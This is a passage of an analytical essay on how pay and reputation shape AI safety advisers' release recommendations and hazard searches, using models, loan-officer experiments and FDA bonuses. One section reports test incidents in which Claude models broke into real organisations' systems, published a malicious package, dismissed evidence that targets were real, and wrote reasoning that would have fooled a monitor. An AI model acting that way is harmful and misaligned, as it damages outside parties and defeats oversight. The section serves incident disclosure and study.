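Launch bonuses and value shares both require a launch. If leadership refuses a recommended release, or the adviser recommends against it, nobody finds out how the release would have gone. Some releases cause harm that nobody notices, and the company then pays as if they had succeeded.

### What a veto does to advice

Whether vetoes make advisers more cautious depends on what a veto costs them. In one version of their paper, Lukyanov and Vlasova put that cost at zero. In the Toulouse version, Lukyanov and Vlasova in effect put it at the adviser's whole reputation. One formula covers both cases and those in between. Let *A* be the share of recommended releases that leadership accepts, and *V* the career value that an adviser loses when leadership vetoes one. The cutoff is then

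*c* = [*F* + *V* × (1 − *A*)/*A*] / (*S* + *b* + *F*).

In the first example, with a success bonus of $300,000, this gives:

| Share accepted | Veto costs nothing | Veto costs $40,000 | Veto costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 51% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | Never recommends |
| 20% | 50% | 70% | Never recommends |

The last column gives the Toulouse result for an adviser whose whole reputation is worth $500,000. One veto is unlikely to destroy a reputation. Oddly, if the adviser's reputation were worth $1 million instead, and the gain from a success and the loss from a failure stayed the same, the bonus needed for a 50 percent cutoff under the Toulouse formula would rise from $550,000 to $800,000.

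A small penalty for being refused is more plausible, since an adviser whose proposals executives keep rejecting may look out of step. In the table, a small penalty matters only when leadership refuses often. But at a company known for refusing most proposals, colleagues would infer little from any one veto, so the penalty might be smallest where vetoes are most common. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge in a footnote that the cutoff may move if observers take refusals as a sign of strict standards.

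They also suggest that leadership would discourage less respected advisers by accepting fewer of their bold proposals. Under their own formula, accepting fewer would discourage these advisers only if a veto has a cost.

Leadership's own standard can make a bonus pointless. Suppose executives can see how confident the adviser is and release a model only at 80 percent confidence or more. The adviser in the example already recommends those releases without a bonus. A bonus of $300,000 per success would lead the adviser to also recommend releases at between 50 and 80 percent confidence. Leadership would reject all of these additional recommendations and still pay for the successes it would have had anyway.

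### Public and confidential vetoes

These formulas assume that a veto gives no information about the release. Lukyanov and colleagues instead consider a reviewer who catches some bad releases and never stops a good one, so every veto shows that the recommendation was bad.

In the example with 400 cases, advisers recommended 200 releases and 75 of them went badly. If the reviewer catches one in five of the bad ones, there are 15 vetoes, 6 for high-ability advisers and 9 for low-ability ones. If outsiders hear about a veto, the adviser's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.40, as it would after a failed release, even though the veto prevented the harm.

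If the vetoes are confidential, outsiders see only that no launch took place. They can't tell the 15 vetoes from the 200 cases in which the adviser gave safe advice, so advisers in both groups have a reputation of 0.493. The marginal adviser's expected loss from recommending falls from 0.020 to 0.004. Part of the loss shifts to advisers who gave safe advice, because outsiders now suspect that some of them had a proposal vetoed.

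Confidentiality can therefore replace some of the pay that encourages risky advice. If a certainly excellent reputation is again worth $2 million more than a certainly poor one, the encouragement deficit without review is about $28,000 at the 50.8 percent cutoff, which was best for the employer in the paper's example. A reviewer who catches 4 percent of bad releases reduces the deficit to about $12,000 if vetoes are public and about $5,000 if they are confidential.

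Confidential vetoes help only in a very narrow range, because advisers stop being too timid at the detection rates given earlier, about 5 percent with confidential vetoes and 7 percent with public ones. Above those rates, advisers are already too bold, and confidentiality makes them bolder. With a reviewer who catches one in five bad releases, leadership could hold the cutoff at 50 percent only by paying for safe advice, about $40,000 each time if vetoes are public and $73,000 if they are confidential. An AI company whose reviewers caught fewer than 7 percent of bad releases would have a bigger problem than timid advisers, so in practice the argument probably favours public vetoes.

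Lukyanov and colleagues say they aren't defending secrecy in general. Their result also assumes that the reviewer never stops a good release. If the reviewer in the 400 cases also stopped one good release in twenty, a public veto would lower the adviser's reputation only to 0.45, since some vetoed advisers would have been right.

They add that a company could pay protection after vetoes instead of after failures, at the same average cost, if it found that easier to justify. Each payment would be much larger, because vetoes are much rarer than failures. With public vetoes and a reviewer who catches 4 percent of bad releases, the company could pay either about $25,500 after each failure or about $613,000 after each veto.

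Keeping vetoes secret also conflicts with the trend towards outside scrutiny. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has given METR's researchers access to its internal systems for safety reviews. If that access covers the files on proposed releases, METR can see whose recommendations the company vetoed, and a safety researcher might want to work there next.

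The conflict is limited because the protection depends only on hiding who gave the advice. A company could publish that its reviewers stopped a release, and why, without naming the person who had recommended it. If outsiders knew that there had been 15 vetoes but not whose proposals they were, the reputations in the example would still be 0.493. In a team of three, however, colleagues would easily guess who had made the recommendation.

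### Releases that never happen

When the adviser recommends against a release and leadership agrees, the company has no result to judge the advice by. In the 400 cases, 75 of the 200 releases that advisers held back would have gone well, and 75 of the releases they recommended went badly. The company's records include only the second kind of mistake.

All of the caution in that example arises because no one observes how withheld releases would have gone. Suppose everyone could. Holding back a good release would lower an adviser's reputation to 0.40, the same as after a failed release, and holding back a bad one would raise it to 0.56, the same as after a successful release. An adviser with 50 percent confidence would then expect a reputation of 0.48 from either recommendation and would have no career reason to prefer the safe one.

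A rival's release of a similar model can partly show how a withheld model would have done. If the two models' outcomes would match 80 percent of the time, an adviser who advised against release has a reputation of 0.45 when the rival's model does well and 0.54 when it does badly. The marginal adviser's expected reputational loss from recommending release then falls by about a third, from 0.020 to 0.013.

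When disasters are rare, a rival's safe release is weak evidence that similar models are safe. Suppose it is equally likely that models of a certain kind each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster or a 0.1 percent chance. If a rival releases one and nothing happens, the probability that these models are the more dangerous kind falls from 50 percent to 47 percent. Yet executives who lost customers to the rival might well conclude that their adviser had been wrong about the danger. Executives who judge this way would reach that conclusion nine times in ten even if the 10 percent figure were correct.

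Executives also get evidence when they overrule an objection and release the model. But they presumably overrule the objections they find weakest, so good results after those releases are weak evidence about the objections they accepted. Lenders can avoid this problem by approving a random sample of applicants they would normally turn down and counting how many repay. An AI company could do something similar with small changes to a product, but it could not responsibly release a model it believed to be dangerous just to check its advisers' judgement.

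### An adviser who avoids the test

Advisers may exploit missing evidence. In a 2023 working paper, Camara and Dupuis studied an expert who can avoid evaluation by recommending inaction. In *Reputation without a Control Group*, Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026) extend the idea to an adviser who holds back one project so that later projects will reveal less.

In one example, an adviser proposes projects to a series of engineering teams and warns that the standard method may not be enough. A team can still use the standard method, which fails if the warning is right, or pay more for an intensive method that always works. Using the standard method shows whether the warning was right. Success with the intensive method shows almost nothing about the warning, because nobody knows whether the extra work was necessary.

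Each new team can learn the standard method from the previous team only by watching that team use it. A team that missed the chance can still work the method out at a small extra cost. If the adviser withholds a project, the next team has nothing to watch and starts without knowing the method.

In the paper's numerical example, a finished project is worth 1. The standard method costs 0.10, or 0.11 for a team that has to work it out, and the intensive method costs 0.76. A high-ability adviser's warnings are right 75 percent of the time and a low-ability adviser's 60 percent. The adviser starts with a reputation of 0.31. The first team uses the standard method and fails, which confirms the warning and raises the adviser's reputation to 0.36.

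The next team knows the standard method and would use it again, for an expected gain of 0.246, compared with 0.240 from the intensive method. The adviser withholds that project, so the adviser's reputation stays at 0.36. The team after that does not know the standard method, which lowers its expected gain to 0.236. They choose the intensive method, so the adviser resumes making proposals. From then on, only about one project in a hundred provides any evidence about the adviser's ability.

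A low-ability adviser can expect this protection to last for 500 projects. At one frontier release a month, that would be almost 42 years. Lashkery and Lukyanov present the number as a feature of their example, not a forecast. They also show that the adviser wouldn't withhold the project if a delay left the next team's knowledge intact, so the adviser delays it to change how the next team works.

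The adviser in this model dislikes swings in reputation, but the caution in the earlier example arises even without that dislike. The teams also can't carry out a project that the adviser withholds, while leadership at an AI company can release an AI model over an objection. The analogy is closer for safeguards. If an adviser recommends releasing an AI model only with strict safeguards, and the release goes well, nobody learns whether the safeguards were needed. The company could find out by relaxing one safeguard for a small group of vetted users, if it still had staff who knew how to run such a trial.

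Trust in an adviser can also change how much people can learn from a result. Lashkery and Lukyanov describe *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) as a study of an expert whose reputation affects how hard other people work to carry out the expert's advice. A release that a respected adviser recommends may go well partly because everyone took the advice seriously.

### Harm that nobody notices

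Even when a release goes ahead, the company may miss the harm. Let *u* be the share of failures that nobody notices. An adviser with confidence *p* can then expect a recorded success with probability

*p* + *u*(1 − *p*).

Measurement errors in both directions can make an adviser bolder or more cautious, as the previous section showed. Missed failures always make the adviser bolder, if the company and the adviser's colleagues treat them as successes. An adviser whose cutoff would be *c*₀ if people noticed every failure now uses

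*c* = (*c*₀ − *u*) / (1 − *u*).

| Share of failures missed | Cutoff without a bonus | Cutoff with a $300,000 success bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 78% | 44% |
| 20% | 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% |

If half of all failures go unobserved, the adviser with the bonus would recommend a release that was certain to fail. Failure protection of $300,000 gives the same cutoffs as the bonus.

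Under the formula, the adviser also accepts 1/(1 − *u*) times as much risk. If leadership wanted advisers to be 99.9 percent sure before recommending a release, and nine out of ten failures went unnoticed, the cutoff would fall to 99 percent.

In these figures, colleagues give full credit for a clean record. If they knew that half of all failures went unnoticed, in the 400 cases a clean record would raise an adviser's reputation only to 0.52 instead of 0.56. A noticed failure would still lower it to 0.40, so the adviser would regain some caution.

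### How many clean releases are enough

A long run of releases without an incident gives leadership some evidence that its advisers' standards were high enough, but it rules out only failure rates above a certain limit. If each release independently has the same chance *x* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* releases is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate not ruled out solves (1 − *x*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large *n* it is about 3/*n*.

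| Clean releases | Time needed at one a month | Highest failure rate not ruled out | If half of failures go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 8 years | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 25 years | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 250 years | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Twelve clean releases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of more than one in five. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean releases, or about 600 if people notice only half of the failures.

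Real releases also provide less evidence than independent ones would. Successive models share training methods, safeguards and tests, so a flaw in one may be present in the next. If 300 successful releases came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent releases, and a failure rate of almost 10 percent would remain possible. The models would also have become more capable over that time, so the record of the early ones would be weak evidence about the latest.

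Counting conversations instead of releases gives a much larger number but measures something different. A million harmless conversations with one model show that it rarely causes harm in ordinary use, though they don't show what it would do in a situation that none of them included.

### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

A serious failure can go unnoticed for months. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day the company found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left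 them online.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were part of these incidents, about one in 23,500. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

That first search, which was automated, missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. If Anthropic had offered a bonus for a first quarter without incidents, it would have paid it in April, about four months before finding the break-in.

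Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but this second search relied on signs of internet access that staff already knew about and on a review by the company's own AI model.

In July Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models themselves, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the transcripts and found that the monitor would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation.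 Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

These incidents happened during testing, so they don't show how often released models cause unnoticed harm. Public use may be easier to monitor because released models have safeguards that were off during the tests, but it also involves many more people and systems that the company can't see. A fifth incident was easier to find because the UK AI Security Institute was running the test itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and reported the model's unauthorised actions on August 4.

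When a search finds no incidents, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect one. METR (2026) announced on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known. Suppose another organisation has a 50 percent chance of having had one incident, and its search would detect an incident 75 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 20 percent chance that an incident happened.

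Under a success bonus, a company that searches harder for failures will find more of them and pay fewer bonuses, so advisers at a company that never looks for failures would have the best records.

### Paying people for a clean record

Often the only person who knows about a failure is the one whose bonus depends on it. In the first example, suppose an adviser discovers that a release caused serious harm, and that nobody else will find out. The gain from keeping quiet depends on the contract:

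| Contract | Adviser's payoff after reporting | Adviser's payoff after hiding | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pay | −$400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $300,000 success bonus | −$400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| $300,000 failure protection | −$100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Both contracts produce a 50 percent cutoff when people notice every failure, but advisers gain four times as much from hiding a failure under the success bonus as under failure protection. If the bonus led advisers to hide a fifth of all failures, the cutoff would fall to 38 percent.

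Employers have long given workers prizes for months without a recorded injury, and safety experts have long suspected that these prizes discourage workers from reporting injuries. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2012 that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes. It heard the same concern from experts but found little research on whether the programmes affected reporting.

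Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters for a study published in 2013. Fewer than half said their workplace reported injuries all or most of the time, and more than 30 percent said it rarely or almost never did. Reporting was half as common where employers disciplined workers for being injured. The survey found hardly any relation between incentive programmes and reporting, so it offers much stronger evidence against punishing people for accidents than against giving small prizes. But a $300,000 bonus is large, and losing it might feel much like a punishment.

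A bonus based on an accurate count of incidents can also reward the wrong thing. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, measured by the rate and potential severity of incidents, and its executives received about two-thirds of the safety bonus available to them. After public criticism, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. The explosion had little effect on the safety measure, which mostly counted smaller accidents.

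## What outcome pay does to the search for hazards

A researcher who finds a serious flaw before a release can prevent a disaster, but the discovery never appears in counts of successes or incidents. Lukyanov and colleagues treat the adviser's evidence as given in their model, but safety researchers produce most of it themselves. They choose which tests to run and when to stop looking, and pay that depends on how a release turns out affects those choices too.

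### What finding a flaw is worth

Take the first example again, with a career gain of $100,000, a career loss of $400,000, and either a success bonus or failure protection of $300,000. Suppose the adviser is about to recommend a release when one more test changes their mind. The effect on their payoff depends on whether the flaw is real:

| Contract | Real flaw | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No extra pay | +$400,000 | −$100,000 |
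| $300,000 success bonus | +$400,000 | −$400,000 |
| $300,000 failure protection | +$100,000 | −$100,000 |

The success bonus adds nothing to the reward for finding a real flaw, because the company doesn't pay it if the release fails or if the adviser recommends against release. However, an adviser who raises a false alarm loses the bonus. Failure protection is worse, because an adviser who finds a real flaw gives up the $300,000 the company would have paid them if they had missed it.

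Suppose the test catches 60 percent of flawed models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. To an adviser with confidence *p* who would otherwise recommend the release, it is worth

(1 − *p*) × 0.6 × (*F* − *f*) − *p* × 0.05 × (*S* + *b*),

before counting the effort of running it. At 90 percent confidence, that comes to $19,500 without extra pay, $6,000 with the success bonus and $1,500 with failure protection. If the test takes $10,000 worth of effort, only the adviser without extra pay will run it.

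The value of the test also depends on how confident the adviser was to begin with:

| Confidence before the test | No extra pay | Success bonus | Failure protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $0 | $83,000 | $20,750 |
| 50% | $0 | $110,000 | $27,500 |
| 80% | $44,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| 90% | $19,500 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| 95% | $7,250 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, an alarm lowers the adviser's confidence to 61 percent. That is below the 80 percent cutoff without extra pay, but above the 50 percent cutoff with either the bonus or the protection. An adviser with either payment would recommend the release anyway, so the test is useless to them.

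The adviser in the first row is inclined to say no. If the model passes the test, the adviser's confidence rises from 45 to 66 percent, which is enough for a recommendation only with the success bonus. The bonus makes the test worth $83,000; without it, there is no reason to run the test. The bonus therefore encourages testing of doubtful proposals, where good news could earn the bonus, but discourages testing of models that everyone already considers safe, where an unexpected flaw would do the most damage.

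Failure protection is a cheaper way than a success bonus to make advisers bolder, but it always does more harm to this kind of search. Let *d* be the share of flawed models that a test catches and *a* the share of sound models it wrongly flags. For an adviser who would recommend release without the test, a success bonus that offsets the encouragement deficit *D* lowers the test's value by *p* × *a* × *D*/*c*. Failure protection that offsets the same deficit lowers it by (1 − *p*) × *d* × *D*/(1 − *c*). The second amount is larger whenever an alarm would bring the adviser's confidence below the cutoff, and only such alarms change the advice.

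### When losses give advisers a reason to look

An adviser who stands to lose enough from a failure will search for hazards despite the bonus. At 90 percent confidence, the $10,000 test is worth running only if the adviser would lose at least $242,000 without extra pay, $467,000 with the success bonus, or $542,000 with failure protection. The adviser's $400,000 career loss meets only the first threshold. If the adviser also held shares that would fall by $100,000 after a failure, and couldn't sell them beforehand, the test would be worth running with the success bonus but not with failure protection.

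This motive weakens if people mistake some failures for successes. If they miss half of the failures, an adviser with the bonus loses nothing on average from a flawed release.

The motive to search for hazards is also very weak when disasters are rare. Suppose an adviser is 99.9 percent sure that a model won't cause a disaster, and would lose $400,000 if it did. On average, the same test saves this adviser only $240, while acting on its false alarms would cost them about $500 in lost bonuses if the success bonus is $10,010. They would do better to skip the test, or to run it and ignore the result.

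Many safety researchers would mind a disaster for reasons unrelated to their careers. If the adviser in the first example would give up another $200,000 to keep a failed release from hurting people, the test is worth $18,000 with the success bonus and $13,500 with failure protection, so the adviser runs it in both cases. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak argued in 2005 that organisations whose staff share their mission can rely less on financial incentives. At a company with such staff, a success bonus may lead to bolder recommendations but reduce the searching that staff would have done without a financial incentive.

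### Work that the bonus doesn't cover

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom warned more generally in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out. If the neglected task matters enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

A safety researcher might divide a 40-hour week between standard tests, which a release needs, and an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has thought of. Suppose the researcher has no preference between the two tasks apart from pay, and would split the time evenly on a fixed salary. If each hour of standard tests raises the expected bonus by $20 and each hour of open-ended search doesn't change it, the researcher will spend all 40 hours on the tests. Even $1 an hour would have this effect. Real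 people do have preferences between tasks, so a small bonus would probably shift fewer hours.

Reputation can also distort the choice of work. In *Why Genius Leads to Adversity*, Katok and Siemsen (2011) ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants chose between easier and harder tasks and others decided how much to reward them for seeming capable. Participants tended to choose harder tasks to improve their reputations, even though these were less likely to succeed. Failing at a very difficult task reveals little about a less capable person's ability. A bonus for success reduced this tendency among less capable participants but made no difference among highly capable ones. Safety researchers might similarly prefer an ingenious new attack on a model to a dull check that is more likely to find something. However, the experiment involved no real task, and its participants knew their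 own ability, unlike the adviser in the main example.

### Searching because colleagues expect it

The damage a failure does to an adviser's reputation depends partly on how hard people think the adviser looked for flaws. If nobody looks, skilled and unskilled advisers miss the same flaws, so a failure reveals little about an adviser's skill. People's expectations can therefore determine whether an adviser searches, as they did for the workers in Gan and Li's model.

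Suppose the adviser loses $400,000 from a failure if colleagues expect careful testing, but only $200,000 if they expect none. At 90 percent confidence and with no bonus, the test is worth $19,500 in the first case and $7,500 in the second. If running the test takes $5,000 of effort, the adviser runs it in both cases. With the $300,000 success bonus, the test is worth $6,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, so the adviser runs it only if colleagues expect careful testing. Careful testing then depends on a shared belief that people test carefully, and a team that loses this belief may not recover it.

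Gan and Li's remedy, a range of private bonuses, doesn't apply here because it relies on bonuses that encourage the desired effort, and a success bonus discourages staff from searching for hazards.

### Findings that only the researcher sees

An adviser who has run a test must also decide whether to report the result. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a similar problem in drug development. A company hires a scientist to work on a drug that may or may not be promising. Everyone can see a final success, but only the scientist sees an encouraging intermediate result.

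Suppose the scientist values the effort of a month's work at $10,000. The drug has a 20 percent chance of succeeding that month if it is promising and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. A scientist who considers both equally likely needs a success bonus of $80,000 to make the month worthwhile. One who has seen the encouraging result knows the drug is promising and needs only $50,000. If the company cut the bonus whenever someone reported good news, scientists would hide it, because working a month for the higher bonus would leave them $6,000 better off on average.

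Li proves that the company gains nothing by basing pay on such reports. Under the best contract, the company sets a series of success bonuses in advance. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then drop to a low, constant level at which only scientists with good news carry on. Li compares this to the US National Institutes of Health, which generally sets the amount for each year of a grant at the start and uses progress reports to decide whether funding continues.

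More informative research can leave both the company and the scientist worse off. When encouraging results are common, a month without one is stronger evidence that the drug is poor. A scientist who secretly does no work doesn't get this evidence and stays optimistic about later bonuses, so the company has to pay more to keep people working.

A safety researcher's most important findings are bad news, and in Li's model bad news can be easier to handle. Under certain conditions, the company stops the project after bad news and the scientist has no reason to hide it. The example suggests why, since a scientist who learned that the drug was poor would expect only $4,000 from the $80,000 bonus, for a month's work that costs $10,000.

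The safety adviser can collect the success bonus without doing another month's work. After an alarm lowers their confidence from 90 to 43 percent, the $300,000 bonus is worth about $129,000 on average if they recommend the release and don't report the alarm. In the first example, the expected career loss from a failure exceeds the combined expected value of the bonus and the reputational gain from a success by about $57,000, so the adviser is honest. If a failure would cost them less than $300,000, they would recommend the release without reporting the alarm.

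### An experiment with loan officers

The closest evidence on how pay affects searching comes from banks, where loan officers examine applications and decide whether borrowers are likely to repay. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited 206 working loan officers in India, typically with ten years' experience. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real past applications for unsecured business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. Each session included four applications for loans that borrowers had repaid on time, one for a loan that had gone bad, and one that the original lender had turned down.

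Cole and colleagues randomly assigned loan officers to three pay schemes. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 rupees for refusing an application. The penalty scheme paid 50 rupees for a good loan, took away 100 for a bad one and paid nothing for refusals. The volume scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad. On average, officers earned about one and a half times their normal hourly wage. In many sessions, they also had to pay to see most sections of an application file, using an allowance they could otherwise keep, which let the researchers directly measure how much officers were willing to search.

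| | Baseline | Penalty | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Bad loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Credits spent on information, per application | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Bank's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

Officers who could lose money searched more and caught more bad loans. After adjustments for differences between sessions, the penalty raised profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan. The evidence on bad loans is a little weaker. Officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan under the penalty scheme, but the difference shrinks to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant when Cole and colleagues compare the same officers and the same loans. The share of correct decisions was almost identical under all three schemes, because officers who refused more bad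 loans also refused more good ones.

Volume pay clearly increased approvals. Its effect on profit is less clear. There was almost no effect in the main comparison, but there was a loss of about $166 per approved loan in the sessions where information cost money.

None of these three schemes is a success bonus, but an earlier draft of *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) also reports tests of two success bonuses. They paid 50 or 100 rupees for approving a good loan and nothing otherwise. Approvals rose by about 10 points with the smaller bonus and 13 with the larger, compared with 8 for volume pay. Loans approved under the penalty scheme were about $290 more profitable on average than those approved under the larger bonus. The larger bonus was five times the volume payment, so its stronger effect on approvals may come from its size.

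The draft includes a simple model that explains why success bonuses discourage searching. An officer gains by examining an application, compared with approving it unseen, only if

share of bad applicants × chance of catching one × (pay for refusing − pay after a default)

is greater than the effort. If a third of applicants are bad and a careful reading catches 60 percent of them, this gain is 2 rupees under the baseline scheme and 20 under the penalty. Under a success bonus it is zero however large the bonus is, because refusals and defaults both pay nothing. The officer's best strategy is to approve everything without reading it. The baseline scheme avoids this only because it pays for refusals.

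Officers didn't go that far. Even under volume pay, they turned down 16 percent of applications, which Cole and colleagues attribute partly to career concerns. As evidence, they note that older officers, who have less of a career ahead of them, opened fewer sections of the file. But in the 2011 draft, older officers spent more time on each application, so age is poor evidence for career concerns here. Officers from private banks, where promotion probably depends more on performance, searched harder than those from public banks, although the private-bank officers cut back sharply under volume pay.

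Paying late removed most of the benefit of the penalty scheme. When officers were paid immediately, the penalty raised spending on information by 0.8 to 1.2 credits per application. When they had to wait three months, the penalty had no detectable effect on that spending. Three months is short compared with the years a company might need to judge an AI release. Delay may have made volume pay less harmful, but the evidence is weak.

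Cole and colleagues also tried giving officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, so that the penalty could take away money they already had as well as that session's earnings. The final version of the paper reports little effect on searching or profit, although the draft reported more searching. If the final result holds for safety staff, a company wouldn't gain much by adding a clawback to a penalty scheme.

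Officers also rated each applicant's risk, and these ratings did not affect the officers' pay. The ratings were about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable under volume pay, as if officers had convinced themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were safer. The effect disappears when Cole and colleagues compare the same officers and loans, so it is weak evidence that pay distorts judgement. The draft reports that success bonuses inflated ratings too, and that the larger bonus inflated them more.

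Differences between officers were larger than the effect of pay. An officer at the 75th percentile for searching opened 45 percent more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from the baseline to the penalty scheme increased the number opened by 23 percent. Altruistic officers searched harder under every scheme, and the researchers found little sign that the effect of pay varied with personality. An AI company that wants thorough searching may therefore gain more from choosing its staff carefully than from changing how it pays them.

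Several differences between the experiment and AI safety work make outcome pay look better than it would at an AI company. One application in six was for a loan that had gone bad, whereas disasters from AI models are rare. More than 90 percent of defaults came within five months, and each could be traced to one borrower and the one officer who had approved the loan. The bank could also measure its losses in money. Officers only had to read files prepared by others, while safety researchers must often invent the test that would reveal a flaw. Cole and colleagues deliberately gave the officers a single task, so the experiment can't show whether pay would have drawn them away from other work.

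### Pay for volume and the reporting of bad news

Volume pay has had similar effects outside the laboratory. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied an American bank that changed how it paid loan officers. According to Cole and colleagues, they found that paying for volume led officers to take more risk and that the loans performed worse. The 2011 draft describes an earlier study by Agarwal and Wang, which found that officers on volume pay approved more applications and made larger and longer loans. A long loan may not default until the officer who approved it has left. An AI company that paid safety staff for each launch would give them much the same incentive.

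Finding bad news is of little use if the person who finds it keeps quiet. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini examined this in 2010 using internal records from an Argentine bank that regularly moved borrowers between loan officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, they reported more bad news about that borrower, and their reports were more accurate. A successor would probably discover the problem, and an officer's career suffered more if someone else exposed it than if the officer admitted it.

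An AI company could rotate the researchers who monitor its released models. Suppose an adviser in the first example discovers that a release caused harm, and would lose $400,000 by admitting it and $600,000 if a successor exposed it. Without extra pay, the adviser will admit it if the successor has at least a 71 percent chance of finding out. With the $300,000 success bonus, that chance has to be at least 80 percent. With failure protection that covers only people who report the failure themselves, 29 percent is enough. Although failure protection discourages people from looking for flaws before a release, it encourages them to admit failures afterwards.

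Rotation probably takes up more staff time at an AI company than at a bank, because a new researcher may need months to understand a model and its safeguards, while a loan officer's successor can read a borrower's accounts in an afternoon.

### Bonuses for faster drug reviews

Drug reviewers resemble safety researchers more than loan officers do, because they look for dangers in a product before the public can use it. In February 2026, Marty Makary, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told staff that the agency would start paying bonuses to reviewers who finished early. The pilot is called the "Reviewer Recognition and Excellence" program (Fortune, 2026). The bonuses would be a few thousand dollars a quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA to Give Staff Bonuses for Speeding Up Drug Reviews* (2026).

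An Associated Press story in Newsday describes how the FDA planned to calculate the bonuses. They would depend on a weighted measure of the time that reviewers and their teams saved, and on ratings of the quality and complexity of their work. The FDA has had review deadlines since the 1990s, when it began charging drug companies fees to pay for more staff, but it had never paid employees directly for meeting or beating them. Officials had not yet explained how they would divide a bonus among the large teams that review a drug.

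The announced criteria don't include whether the reviewer recommends approval, so this isn't a success bonus, but each additional check still costs the reviewer money. If another week of checking reduces a reviewer's bonus by $500 and has a 1 percent chance of revealing a serious danger, the reviewer has to value that discovery at $50,000 or more to keep looking. Quality ratings could offset this if raters can tell that a check is missing, but they are less likely to notice that a reviewer never looked for a danger nobody had suspected.

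Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the data. Missing a deadline embarrasses the agency but doesn't reduce the reviewer's pay, so a personal bonus might have a stronger effect.

The pilot may never provide an answer. The first payments were due around August, but Makary left the FDA in May, and no public report appears to confirm that the agency made them. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that Makary's separate scheme for very fast reviews of selected drugs has awarded nothing new since he left, though the health department says the scheme continues.

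FDA staff already had reason to doubt promises about bonuses. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that in June 2025 someone put up a sign in a headquarters cafeteria showing 388 days since employees had last received their annual performance award.

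## Pay that does not depend on how a release turns out

Pay that does not depend on outcomes can still discourage careful checking, as the FDA's planned bonuses might. An AI company that stops paying safety staff for outcomes therefore has to choose carefully what to pay them for instead. Banks faced the same question about their risk officers after the financial crisis. A risk officer who objects to a profitable trade is in much the same position as a safety researcher who objects to a launch.

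### Pay like a bank's risk officer

The Financial Stability Forum, an international body now called the Financial Stability Board, published the *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), which call on banks to pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to match their key role. Risk staff help produce the measures that determine other people's bonuses, so they can't be neutral if their own pay depends on short-term results. If the bank pays them too little, it may get less capable people with less authority.

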